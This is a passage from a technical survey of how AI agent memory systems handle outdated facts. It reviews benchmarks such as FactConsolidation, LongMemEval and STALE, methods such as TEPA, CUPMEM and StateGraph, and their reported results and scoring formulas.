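FactConsolidation contains only the order in the first row, where both explanations predict the same mistake. If the errors persisted with the order in the second row, the cause would be age. If they disappeared, the cause would be familiarity, and if there were fewer of them, that would suggest both contribute. Researchers could also use invented people and places that the model has learned nothing about. Poikarayil and colleagues proposed both tests but ran neither.

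The answer affects how far the 44.6% applies to personal assistants, because no model learned in training that this woman's sister lives in Leeds. If familiarity causes most of the errors, the experiment overstates the danger for personal facts such as addresses and jobs, and is a better guide to public facts such as who runs a company.

### Taking the choice of version away from the model

If models are bad at choosing between versions, a program could choose for them. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tried this on FactConsolidation. Their system works in three steps:

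1. A keyword search retrieves ten statements.
2. A language model lists every statement that answers the question, with its number and the answer it gives, but doesn't pick one.
3. Ordinary code picks the answer with the highest number.

For the *Figaro* question, the model should list both Beaumarchais and Kyd, and the code then picks Kyd without any knowledge of the theatre.

With GPT-4o-mini, this raised average accuracy on single-hop questions from 67% to 78%, compared with asking the model to answer directly from the same ten statements. On the longest list, it raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, and GPT-4o reached 93%. On multi-hop questions, where the system repeats the procedure for each link, GPT-4o-mini reached only 27% on the longest list and GPT-4o only 41%. Reddy and Challaram report that they beat every system in the benchmark's published comparison, but the version of the comparison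 they used doesn't include GPT-5-mini, which scored 28% on multi-hop questions, slightly better than their result with GPT-4o-mini.

The paper's original title was *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, but a later experiment in the revised version weakens the case for that advice. Reddy and Challaram kept the list of candidates but had GPT-4o-mini, instead of code, pick the newest one. Average accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%, and on the longest list it didn't fall at all. Among the 205 cases with at least two candidates, code was right 96% of the time and the model 90%. The model could therefore usually pick the newest statement once the competing ones were in a short list. Most of the improvement over the direct-answer version came from writing out that list first or from other changes, since that version also used a different prompt and a more random output setting.

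Picking the highest number is easy, but the system must first recognise which statements concern the same thing. Reddy and Challaram examined about 30 wrong answers and attributed roughly a quarter to confusion about the subject and another quarter to a failure to match the relation. In about a tenth, the model listed no candidates. These are rough categories from a small sample, but matching seems to have caused about half of the remaining errors, even though the statements follow simple templates.

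Conversation is harder. A woman might mention that she is helping her sister unpack ten minutes from York Minster, and the model has to recognise this as a new address. If it doesn't, the code sees only Leeds and returns it. If she has two sisters, a careless match would replace one sister's address with the other's. (The STALE benchmark tests changes that a user only implies.)

The method showed no advantage in a more conversational test. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about long simulated chats between users and assistants. Its knowledge-update questions are about something in the user's life that has changed, and the user usually reveals the facts in passing while asking for help with something else. On 45 of these questions, Reddy and Challaram's system got 26 right and the direct answer got 29, a difference that could easily be chance. Three of the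 five questions that only the direct answer got right called for "yes" or "no", and the system returned the supporting fact instead. Another asked for the user's previous status, so the newest entry was the wrong one.

Deleting old facts would make questions about the past unanswerable. *CALM* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) keeps superseded memories in the store and decides for each question whether the model should see them. If a user has moved from Seattle to Boston, the system withholds the Seattle memory when the user asks about their current city and supplies it when they ask where they used to live. CALM scored between 81% and 95% on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions, depending on which model wrote the answers. It had the best result with GPT-4.1-mini, but a rival system, LightMem, did slightly better with GPT-4o-mini.

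A rule that favors the newest entry also assumes that the entries have a meaningful order. *MoM* (2026) tests a case in which two reports place the same object in different locations and nothing indicates which is more recent or reliable. A store that keeps only the last entry confidently returns one location and is right half the time. The paper's own system kept both reports and flagged the conflict in all 140 trials. After a later check resolved the conflict, the system answered correctly 97.9% of the time.

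### Answers that contain both values

LongMemEval uses GPT-4o to judge answers, with a separate rule for knowledge-update questions. The judge should accept a response that contains "some previous information along with an updated answer" as long as the updated answer is the required one. This is sensible for a reply such as "She moved from Leeds to York", but as worded, the rule would probably also accept "She lives in Leeds or York", which doesn't identify her current city.

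Wu and colleagues checked the judge against human experts on 60 knowledge-update answers, and the two agreed every time. This shows that the judge applies the rule reliably, but not that the rule catches answers based on outdated facts. The rule is still in use, and *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of memory systems, reproduces it word for word.

Scores under this rule are now close to the maximum. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) tested a memory system that used Claude Opus to write the answers, and it got 70 of 72 knowledge-update questions right. Under a slightly stricter rule, which rejects answers containing only part of the required information, it got 69. Neither rule penalises old information, so it is unknown how many of the 70 answers also contained some.

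Simple text matching can produce more obvious errors. FactConsolidation counts an answer as correct if it contains the right value. In Poikarayil and colleagues' experiment, the updated author of *Our Mutual Friend* was Charles Darwin, and Qwen2.5-7B replied "Charles Darwin (incorrect, replaced by Charles Dickens)". The reply gave the old value and explicitly labelled the new one incorrect, but the scoring marked it correct because it contained Darwin's name. They found only two such mixed answers in the swapping experiment, so this hardly affects the results.

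*PACMI* (2026) uses a more careful rule. Its judge checks separately whether the answer is correct and whether it treats an outdated memory as current. An old value doesn't count against the answer if it appears only for contrast or as history. "She moved from Leeds to York" would pass both checks, while "Leeds or York" should fail the second.

### A score that subtracts for outdated facts

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, combine both considerations in one number, which they call Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy. For each question, they list the current facts that a good answer should include and the obsolete ones that it should leave out. The score is then

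score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − A))

where P is the share of current facts that the answer includes, A is the share of obsolete facts that it leaves out, and λ is the number of obsolete facts divided by the total number of facts on both lists. Suppose a question about the sister has one current fact (York) and one obsolete fact (Leeds), so that λ is 0.5. An answer that uses only York scores 1. An answer that uses both scores 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and an answer that uses only Leeds scores 0.

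They applied this to Memora, a benchmark of simulated conversations between an assistant and ten invented users. The histories average 155 sessions for a week, 615 for a month and 1,991 for a quarter. To answer the questions, the assistant has to remember facts, reason from them or make recommendations. Three language models judge each item on the lists by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human ones 88% of the time.

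Six memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini to write the answers, lost an average of 18.2 points for obsolete facts on the weekly histories and 29.5 on the quarterly ones, out of a maximum of 300 across the three kinds of task. The systems also recalled fewer current facts as the histories grew, so the deduction rose from about 12% of the points they had earned for current facts to about 29%.

Uddin and colleagues conclude that the systems rely more and more on information they should have revised or discarded. That is plausible, but the formula may account for part of the increase. Longer histories contain more changes. If the questions therefore list more obsolete facts relative to current ones, λ rises and the same rate of misuse lowers the score more.

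Language models that read the conversations directly, without a memory system, showed the opposite trend. Without extended reasoning, their average deduction fell from 32.6 points to 17.8. Uddin and colleagues don't regard this as an improvement, because the longer histories no longer fit in the models' context windows. The models repeated fewer outdated facts partly because those facts were no longer in the window, and they lost current facts in the same way.

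The deduction also changes how some of the systems rank. On the monthly histories, MemoryOS earned 113 points for current facts, A-Mem 112 and Nemori 105. After the deduction, Nemori had 90 and moved ahead of MemoryOS with 84 and A-Mem with 83. (LangMem came first on those histories either way.)

Outdated facts were the main cause of error in only some tasks. For each task, Uddin and colleagues examined 25 mistakes made by the best memory system. In remembering and reasoning, the system had usually retrieved only some of the facts it needed. In recommending, 16 of the 25 mistakes came from old preferences that the system had failed to drop. For example, the assistant suggested a historical biography to a user who had lost interest in non-fiction and taken up contemporary novels.

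## Facts that reverse: when memory does worse than no memory

Obsolete statements lowered accuracy in the experiments above, but Qwen2.5-7B still did better with its flawed memory than with none. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a test in which an agent does worse with its memory than without it. They also built a memory system, called TEPA, to prevent this.

### A rule that holds and then reverses

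Zhou and colleagues ran 50 random versions of a test in which an agent has to pick a software tool for each of 160 tasks. A hidden rule decides which tool works. The tasks are split into four phases of 40. What the agent learns at the start stays correct through the second phase but becomes wrong in the third, when the rule reverses. The fourth phase returns to earlier conditions. The task descriptions look much the same throughout, so the agent gets no warning that the rule has changed. The table gives success rates in the third phase.

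| Memory | How it works | Success after reversal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Stores nothing | 0.309 |
| Append-only | Keeps every entry in use | 0.210 |
| Last write wins | Replaces an entry when a newer success arrives | 0.210 |
| Reactive forgetting | Clears the memory after a failure | 0.796 |
| TEPA | Revokes contradicted entries | 0.950 |

In a second version, the agent processed real CSV and JSON files with real software libraries, and the results were nearly identical (0.203 for append-only memory, 0.298 for no memory and 0.950 for TEPA).

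"Last write wins" replaces old entries with new ones, but it does no better than keeping everything because it records a tool only when the tool has worked. After the reversal, the agent looks up the old tool, tries it and fails. The failure isn't recorded, so the agent looks up the same tool for the next task and fails again. Only a success with another tool would replace the old entry, and an agent that keeps following that entry rarely tries another tool.

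The method works well when the new value is stated plainly. On a short FactConsolidation list, last-write-wins and TEPA both scored 0.890, compared with 0.583 for append-only memory.

TEPA's score of 0.950 means two mistakes in 40 tasks. An agent that had to find the new tool by trial and error would probably make more, since the agent without memory succeeds less than a third of the time. The evidence TEPA receives after a failed task therefore probably also reveals which tool would have worked. Real failures often reveal less. For example, a rejected booking shows that the saved details are wrong, but not what the right ones are. Revocation is still essential to the result, because TEPA scored only 0.211 with revocation switched off.

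### Measuring the harm

Zhou and colleagues define a pollution index, which expresses the damage as a share of what the agent would achieve with no memory:

pollution index = (no-memory score − memory score) / no-memory score

For append-only memory after the reversal, the index is (0.309 − 0.210) / 0.309, or about 0.32. The agent succeeded roughly a third less often with the memory than without it. A negative index means the memory helped.

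The agents in these tests are fixed programs, not language models, so the scores show what happens to an agent that trusts its memory by design. Other experiments have found the same effect with language models. In Ren and Zhang's simulated apps, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 18% of tasks after unannounced changes when it had memory and 69% when it did not. When the answer to a question it had already solved changed, the model with memory gave the old answer all 1,260 times.

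In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had models cross a grid of ice and holes using 64 notes about which cells were safe. In one set of runs, about 14% of the notes were out of date. The models could also see the whole current grid, so they didn't need the notes. Even so, adding the notes raised the share of runs in which GPT-4o fell into a hole from 28% to 74%. The increase varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 30% to 50%, and Qwen3.6 only from 8% to 12%.

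The index makes these experiments roughly comparable:

| Experiment | No memory | With stale memory | Pollution index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues, choosing tools | 0.309 | 0.210 | 0.32 |
| Zhou and colleagues, user preferences | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.84 |
| Ren and Zhang, simulated apps | 0.689 | 0.184 | 0.73 |
| Sun and Zhang, GPT-4o reaching the goal | 0.288 | 0.144 | 0.50 |

The preference test has the highest index partly because the program did so well there without memory. Revocation removed the harm on this test, but even the best version of TEPA, which tests new entries before using them, was statistically no better over the whole test than no memory.

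### When stale entries outweigh current ones

A store usually contains both stale and current entries, and the current ones may help enough to make up for the rest. Zhou and colleagues show that memory does more harm than good when

chance that a stale entry is shown × chance that the agent follows it > benefit of the entries that are still current

Suppose an assistant handles 60 of 100 requests correctly with no memory and would handle 75 with only current notes. The benefit of memory, measured as the improvement over no memory, is 0.15. If a stale note turns up in 30% of requests and the assistant follows it in 80% of those, the loss is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. The assistant then handles 51 requests correctly, 9 fewer than with no memory. If it followed stale notes only 40% of the time, the loss would be 0.12 and it would handle 63 requests correctly, 3 more than with no memory.

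This calculation assumes that the assistant would have been right each time without the stale note, which is reasonable when the memory store also contains the correction. When nobody has announced the change, the assistant would have failed some of those requests anyway, so the stale note does less harm.

Counting every mistake equally can also understate the harm. After the changes, Ren and Zhang's agent completed 43% of the tasks that required an action, such as a payment, with its memory and 37% without it, so memory still improved its success rate. But nearly all the actions on the wrong target came from the agent with memory, and paying a stranger is worse than making no payment. Zhou and colleagues give a more general formula that multiplies the two chances by the loss from each mistake.

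Switching memory off can also hurt performance. When nothing changed in the simulated apps, the agent with memory succeeded more often than the one without (83% against 72%) and used less than half the resources per success.

### How TEPA revokes an entry

TEPA's procedure can be followed with the sister's address:

1. The system turns each observation into a key, which identifies the subject, and a value, which is the claim about it. Here the key is "sister's city" and the value is "Leeds".
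2. Each later observation with the same key and value adds one to the entry's support count. An observation with the same key and a different value, such as "York", adds one to its conflict count.
3. From these counts the system estimates how likely the entry is to be valid: (support + 1) / (support + conflict + 2).
4. It revokes the entry if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate for the key falls below 0.34 with at least three outcomes to go on.
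5. A revoked entry moves to an archive. Ordinary searches no longer return it, but the system keeps it for inspection and can bring it back if new evidence supports it.
6. A new value becomes a candidate after three supporting observations and goes into use once its own estimate reaches 0.6.

The check on recent outcomes matters most after a sudden change. An entry with three supporting observations and no conflicts has an estimate of 4/5, or 0.8, and it takes nine contradictions to bring that below 0.3 (4/14 is about 0.29). But two failures in the last three outcomes give a recent success rate of 0.333, just low enough to revoke the entry at once. When Zhou and colleagues extended the check to cover older outcomes, the system adapted more slowly.

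These thresholds suit tools, where a single failure may be an accident. They would be too slow to register a change that a user states clearly once, such as her sister's move to York.

The procedure also depends on good keys, which were provided in the experiments. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's score after the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777, still far above the scores of the alternatives that keep the old rule. Conversation is likely to be harder, because people often imply a conflict without stating it. Another memory system, CUPMEM, tries to address this problem. On a very long list of facts, TEPA answered none of a small set of questions correctly, while append-only memory answered 35% correctly.

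*When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) proposes a signal that needs no keys. The system counts how often the agent succeeds and fails after retrieving each memory, and treats a low success rate as a reason to suppress that memory. In an idealised simulation, ranking memories this way closely matched their true usefulness (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

But the counts record only that a memory was present, not that it caused the outcome. When the simulated agent used certain memories mainly on hard tasks, those memories looked bad because the tasks were hard, and the correlation fell to about −0.33. Deleting the lowest-ranked memories would then tend to remove useful ones. Simsek also advises against retiring a memory that the agent has seldom retrieved, since a few failures are weak evidence against it.

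### How much of the difference between systems is staleness?

The chance that an agent follows a stale entry is hard to observe in a working memory system. In *Fortunate Recall*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) use a simpler measure: whether the retrieved entries include harmful stale material. Their test has 516 questions about 40 invented people whose circumstances change over 18 simulated months. A language model judges whether the ten entries a system retrieves are good enough to pass. The pass rate was 0.758 without stale material and 0.060 with it.

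If a share s of the retrieved sets contains stale material, the overall pass rate should be

pass rate = (1 − s) × 0.758 + s × 0.060

FR-Graphiti, one of their own systems, had stale material in 8% of its retrieved sets, compared with 27% for Mem0. Given pass rates of 0.758 without stale material and 0.060 with it, FR-Graphiti's expected pass rate is 0.92 × 0.758 + 0.08 × 0.060, or about 0.70, and Mem0's is about 0.57. The predicted gap of 13 percentage points is close to the observed gap of 12, which looks like good evidence that staleness explains the difference.

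However, the calculation assumes that the rates of 0.758 and 0.060 are the same for every system. Applying the formula to all the systems they tested shows how poorly this can work:

| System | Sets with stale material | Expected pass rate | Actual pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MemoryOS | 7% | 71% | 70.5% |
| FR-Graphiti | 8% | 70% | 73% |
| Memory-R1 | 15.3% | 65% | 66.9% |
| FR-Bank | 15.5% | 65% | 76.9% |
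| Mem0, newer extraction model | 21.5% | 61% | 67.1% |
| Mem0, default | 27% | 57% | 61% |
| A-MEM | 30.4% | 55% | 65.3% |

Memory-R1 and FR-Bank (another of the paper's own systems) have almost the same amount of stale material, but their pass rates differ by ten points. Mullick and Tüzün cite this pair and conclude that the assumption is false. Systems also differ in how well they find the right entry when no stale entries interfere, so reducing staleness is only one way to improve them.

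The drop from 0.758 to 0.060 probably also exaggerates how badly stale entries affect final answers. Mullick and Tüzün say the pass rate measures how clean the retrieved entries are, so a set with stale material may fail even if a model could have answered correctly from it. The pass rate can also overstate how useful the entries are. MemoryOS had the least stale material and passed 70.5% of the time, but when GPT-5.4 answered from its entries, only 13.2% of the answers were correct. Its summaries were often too general to contain anything that could be wrong. FR-Bank had twice as much stale material, but 31.2% of the answers based on its entries were correct.

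### The cost of deleting too readily

A system that removes more entries to lower its share of stale ones will also remove some that are still true. Mullick and Tüzün found this when they tested FR-Bank on BEAM, a benchmark built by other researchers. On 70 questions about updated facts, FR-Bank got 33 right with its rules for retiring entries and 43 with those rules switched off. In most of the questions where the two versions disagreed, a key was too broad, so a new entry about one thing retired a current entry about another. For example, if the key were just "sister", an entry about her new job could retire the one with her address.

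Some changes are only temporary. If the sister spends two weeks in Bristol, an assistant that always keeps the latest city would replace York with Bristol, and would keep sending the woman there after her sister had gone home. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of assistants that work with the same user over a long period, instructs the model to delete as little as possible when updating memory and not to let a temporary restriction reverse a stable memory. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) asks for recommendations before and after a short-term interest expires, to test whether the system uses the interest while it lasts and then drops it.

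Tentative plans need similar care. Mullick and Tüzün's system keeps the memory "lives in Istanbul" when a user says she is thinking about moving to London, and retires it only when she says she has moved.

A fact can also become true again. TEPA can restore an archived entry when this happens, but only with new evidence, and this requirement may slightly hurt its performance. Across all 160 tasks, TEPA beat append-only memory by 16.7 percentage points. Its 74-point lead in the third phase, which has a quarter of the tasks, contributes 18.5 points to the overall result, so TEPA must have done worse in the other three phases, by an average of about 2.4 points. Some of that loss may come from the return phase, where append-only memory was still using the old rule.

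The entries alone may not show whether an old fact is true again. Suppose the store receives the sister's address as Leeds, then York, then Leeds. She may have moved back, or the woman may have pasted in an old email with the Leeds address. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, points out that a system that sees only the values and their order receives the same input in both cases. It must therefore give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. A better model would not help, because the input doesn't show whether the last entry reports a change or repeats an old statement.

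Yadav tested the second case with 130 changes taken from software fixes. A memory that retired old values when new ones arrived answered 98.5% of questions correctly. When the old statements appeared again, it treated them as updates and its accuracy fell to 10.8%, compared with 53.1% for an ordinary search that retired nothing. Refusing to reinstate any retired value brought accuracy back to 97.7%. This rule would give the wrong answer whenever a change really had been undone, a case Yadav did not test. Yadav recommends recording, where possible, whether the source of an entry has the authority to report a change.

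Deleting old entries also leaves an assistant unable to answer questions about the past, so CALM keeps them but withholds them when a question is about the present. Mullick and Tüzün prove that a store needs some third option like this. If it can only keep or delete an entry, and treats every kept entry alike, it must fail on either questions about the past or questions about the present. If both kinds are equally common, it's wrong half the time, even if it decides at random what to keep.

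Showing a model the old entry can reduce its accuracy even when the change is clearly explained. In another of Yadav's experiments, a model answered 95.4% of questions about current values correctly when it saw only the current value. Accuracy fell to 84.6% when it saw both the old and current values, with wording that made clear which was which.

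## Changes the user never announces: the STALE benchmark

TEPA can revoke an entry once a later observation gives a different value for the same key, but people often report changes without giving such a value. Suppose a man tells an assistant that he enjoys cycling to work. Months later, he says that he broke his leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. A week later, he asks for a commute plan. Because he never said that he stopped cycling, an assistant that relies on its saved note will plan a bike commute.

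Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) use this example in *STALE* to introduce a benchmark of what they call implicit conflicts, or implied changes. A change is implied if the new statement, combined with ordinary knowledge of the world, makes the old belief untenable, and if no message negates the old belief, corrects it or marks it as out of date. "I can't cycle any more" would be an explicit contradiction, like those in FactConsolidation.

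Some implied changes concern the same attribute as the old belief. For example, the man might mention that he gets a lot of reading done on the train to the office. He doesn't mention the bike, but the remark implies that he now travels to work another way. The broken leg is a knock-on change, because a fact about his health undermines a belief about his commute. To notice it, a system has to infer the link between the two, which he never states.

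### Four hundred scenarios and three questions

Chao and colleagues started from a list of 104 everyday attributes, such as commuting, bedtime, debt and pets. For each scenario, one language model wrote a statement that establishes a fact about an invented user, and another wrote a later statement that undermines the fact without mentioning it. A model then checked each pair, and the researchers reviewed by hand the pairs that passed, editing or rejecting some. This produced 400 scenarios, half with same-attribute changes and half with knock-on changes.

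Chao and colleagues turned the two statements into short chats and placed them in a history of 50 sessions, about 150,000 tokens long. The other 48 sessions come from LongMemEval. A filter removed sessions that contradicted or followed up on the old fact, as well as sessions after the change that followed up on the new one. The chat about the broken leg is therefore the only evidence that anything has changed. They also dated the questions so that the change should still apply, since a broken leg may no longer affect how someone commutes a year later.

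Each scenario has three questions, 1,200 in all. The wording here is adapted to the cycling example:

| Question | Example | A good answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Does the user still cycle to work? | Recognises that he probably doesn't |
| False premise | Since the user cycles to work every day, which scenic route could he try tomorrow? | Questions the premise or mentions the injury |
| Advice | I have to be at the office tomorrow morning. What's the best way to get there? | Suggests something he can do with a broken leg |

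The model answers each question in a separate call, so the direct question can't remind it of the injury before it gives advice. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reads the old fact, the new fact and the link between them, and marks each answer pass or fail. Advice that is too vague fails even if it doesn't rely on the old fact.

### Recognising a change and acting on it

The table gives the percentage of direct, false-premise and advice questions that each system passed, in that order. The memory systems LightMem and Mem0 used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers.

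| System | Same-attribute changes | Knock-on changes | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 30 / 71 | 69 / 14 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 4 / 39 | 42 / 3.5 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 10 / 42.5 | 21 / 9 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 1 / 23.5 | 21.5 / 0.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 2 / 29 | 9 / 2 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 0 / 11 | 9.5 / 0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
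| Mem0 | 17 / 1 / 22 | 3.5 / 0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |

(The result for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the project's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem* (by icedreamc).)

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the existing systems by a wide margin, but its scores depended heavily on how the question was worded. On same-attribute changes, it nearly always recognised that the old fact was out of date when asked directly, but it objected less than a third of the time when the question assumed the old fact. Qwen3.5-27B's score fell even further, from 76% to 4%. Knock-on changes were harder for almost every system on almost every question.

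Adding a memory system to GPT-4o-mini usually didn't help. Only LightMem clearly improved on the model alone, while Mem0, Zep, LiCoMemory and A-MEM all scored between 5% and 8.3%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the memory systems, because they had to find the two relevant chats in the full history. That history didn't fit into GPT-4o-mini's context window, so Chao and colleagues gave the model alone a shortened version that always kept those chats.

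*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model identified a change when asked about it but failed to apply it later. A user who used to be asleep by 10:30 p.m. took an evening job and began getting home after midnight. When asked directly, the model answered that the schedule had changed, and it refused to plan around the old bedtime. Then the user's landlord offered a rent reduction for locking the courtyard gate at 10:15 every night. The model discussed whether it was safe to step outside at that hour but did not account for the user being at work.

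### Later results

*HEAMS* includes a more recent run of STALE, with both types of change combined:

| What the model could use | Direct | False premise | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 0.75% | 6.75% | 24.25% |
| Letta | 35.75% | 20.5% | 53% |
| MilaMem | 53.25% | 43% | 72.25% |
| HippoRAG | 59.25% | 42.25% | 68% |
| The whole history | 71.5% | 67.5% | 70.5% |

With the whole history, the average is about 70%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2%. Most of the improvement is on false-premise questions. MilaMem and HippoRAG gave advice about as well as a model with the whole history, but they did worse on the other two questions.

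The first row of *HEAMS* is also a useful baseline. A model that knew nothing about the user still passed 24% of the advice questions, presumably because some advice happens to suit the new situation. GPT-5.4 averaged 23% on advice in the original test, so it may have got little benefit from having the history. (The two runs may differ in other ways, so this is only a rough comparison.)

Not all newer models do well. Xiong and colleagues adapted the 200 knock-on scenarios so that a team of agents shares the history and the agent that answers was absent when the change came up. With an ordinary shared memory, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 70% across the three questions, but DeepSeek V4 Flash only 22%. Gemini 3 Flash passed 67% of the false-premise questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 14% on the same scenarios in the original test. The models, prompts and judges differ, but such a large gap suggests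 that false-premise scores depend a good deal on the set-up.

### Why LightMem failed with the evidence in front of it

Chao and colleagues examined LightMem in detail because it was the best of the existing memory systems. They checked whether the new evidence was among the 20 entries that it retrieved for each question:

| Question | New evidence retrieved | Old entry ranked first | Wrong despite new evidence |
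| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 77.5% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
| False premise | 77.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Advice | 67.8% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

LightMem found the chat about the broken leg for most questions, so failed searches explain only a minority of the errors. The old entry usually came first on direct and false-premise questions, probably because both mention cycling. It came first much less often on advice questions, which don't mention cycling, but the model still gave bad advice in 78.6% of the cases where it had the new evidence.

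LightMem's errors began when it saved the new evidence. For each new entry, it looks up the three most closely related old ones and checks whether they need updating. The outdated entry was among these three in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update. It therefore corrected the old fact in about 2% of all cases. In the rest, the old entry stayed in the store beside the new one, like the cycling note beside the note about the leg.

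In one example, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. The model said so when asked directly, but it still supplied neighbourhood resources in Seattle when asked for them. The Seattle entry was the first search result, and the best entry about Austin was the tenth.

*MEME* (2026) reports similar failures on a separate benchmark. Most memory systems stored both the change and the rule that linked it to another fact, but failed either to retrieve the change or to use it in the answer. Retrieval was a larger part of the problem there. For instance, a question about someone's commute time may share no words with the entry that says they changed jobs.

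Chao and colleagues also looked at attention in two Qwen models that read the whole history. When the advice was correct, the models tended to give relatively more attention to the newer chat than to the older one, especially in the middle layers. The models gave little attention to the older chat while processing the newer one, so they may not have reconciled the two before they reached the question. These are only correlations, based on at most 20 examples per group, and easier scenarios could produce both the attention pattern and the correct answers. Guo and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the attention directly.

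### CUPMEM: judging old entries when new evidence arrives

Chao and colleagues built a memory system, CUPMEM, that looks for outdated entries as soon as it receives new evidence. It sorts everything it knows about a user into ten areas, such as health, work and transport, each with several slots. In the cycling example, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The system extracts "has a broken leg" from the new chat and files it under health.
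2. It compares the new fact with any entry in the same slot, and adds, refines or replaces an entry there.
3. A language model predicts which other areas the injury could affect. Transport is an obvious candidate, so the system fetches "cycles to work". It also searches the rest of the store for a few entries that the prediction may have missed.
4. A language model judges each old entry. It can keep the entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown. The injury rules out cycling but doesn't reveal how the man will travel instead, so the commute becomes unknown.
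5. When the man asks a question, the system works out what the question assumes and checks this against the store. It then answers from the entries that are still active, and treats stale ones only as history.

Step 3 lets CUPMEM review the commute, which TEPA would leave unchanged because the injury has a different key. CUPMEM still can't detect the silent drift that Ren and Zhang describe, because nothing triggers a review of the commute if the man never mentions his leg.

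With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%:

| Type of change | Direct | False premise | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same-attribute | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| Knock-on | 89% | 75% | 43% |

The system did nearly as well on knock-on changes as on same-attribute ones when asked directly, so the wider search seems to work. Its advice scores are much weaker, far above GPT-4o-mini's own 11% and 1.5% but well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%. The design may explain part of this. When a user asks about getting to a meeting, the system has to work out which stored facts matter. Marking the commute "unknown" also stops the model from suggesting the bike but gives it nothing specific to suggest instead, and vague advice fails.

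The same researchers designed STALE and CUPMEM, so results from other teams matter. Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMEM with a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 60 knock-on scenarios. It passed 80.6% of the questions, compared with 33.3% for ordinary shared memory, and scored 75% on advice. The weak advice in the original test may therefore have been due more to GPT-4o-mini than to CUPMEM. However, CUPMEM used about two million tokens per scenario, around nine times as many as ordinary shared memory.

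*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower score of 51.7% for its own reimplementation of CUPMEM. That was still far above Mem0, Zep and A-MEM, which scored between 3% and 6% in the same comparison. Judging old entries early seems to help in general. The best result in *MEME* also came from a system that worked out the consequences of a change when saving it, using Claude Opus 4.7 and memory files. That system still scored lower than the model did when given the correct facts, and it used about 23 times as many tokens as the baseline.

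Wang and colleagues also warn that a search for related entries can turn up facts that don't depend on the one that changed. The man's broken leg undermines "cycles to work", but not "owns a road bike" or "prefers quiet routes". Their system, StateGraph, tests each link by checking whether the second fact would still hold if the first one failed and everything else stayed the same. It retires a fact only if that fact depended on the one that changed and nothing else supports it. If the link is weak, it marks the fact as uncertain.

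StateGraph scored 52.0% on STALE, practically the same as the reimplemented CUPMEM. On the 50 cases that Wang and colleagues wrote themselves, it beat CUPMEM by 7 points when a change had one step of consequences and by 26 points when it had three or more. An example with three steps is a broken leg that rules out cycling, which makes the usual departure time wrong, which makes an early meeting impractical. Fifty cases written by the system's own designers are weak evidence, but long chains like this are a plausible weakness of CUPMEM.

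### Repairing the answer after the model has written it

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, check the answer before the user sees it instead of changing the memory. The obvious check, which lists the claims in a draft answer and compares each with the memory, works badly for advice because a draft can depend on an old fact without stating it. "Leave at 8:10 and take the river path" assumes that the man can cycle, but it contains no claim about his leg. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it found the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions and all answers to false-premise questions, but in only 38% of advice.

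Sun and He's system therefore also works in the opposite direction, listing what has changed in the user's life and checking whether the draft fits each change. A language model proposes changes, such as "cycles to work" becoming "can't cycle", and supports each with one quotation for the old state and another for the new. Ordinary code then checks that both quotations come from the store and that the second is more recent. If they pass, the system rewrites the draft.

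Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the drafts from short excerpts of the history. An earlier version of the system checked drafts in both directions but didn't verify the proposed changes.

| Version | Direct | False premise | Advice | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts without checking | 45.3% | 17.0% | 56.3% | 39.5% |
| Earlier version | 73.5% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 68.6% |
| With verified changes | 71.5% | 71.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |

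The earlier version brought most of the overall improvement. The verified changes added five points, mainly on advice, where CUPMEM had been weakest. To test whether the extra evidence and model calls explained these five points, Sun and He ran a version that had both but didn't look for changes. It scored 69.2%, so the search for changes accounts for most of the five-point gain.

Checking the quotations did little to improve accuracy, because the model seldom proposed a change that failed the check. The code that runs the check also can't detect whether the new statement undermines the old one, so it would accept a proposal that buying a new helmet had ended the man's cycling. Sun and He planted 900 proposals with faults such as reversed dates or missing evidence, and the code rejected all of them. It also accepted all 290 planted proposals in which both quotations were genuine and correctly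 dated but the new fact didn't replace the old one.

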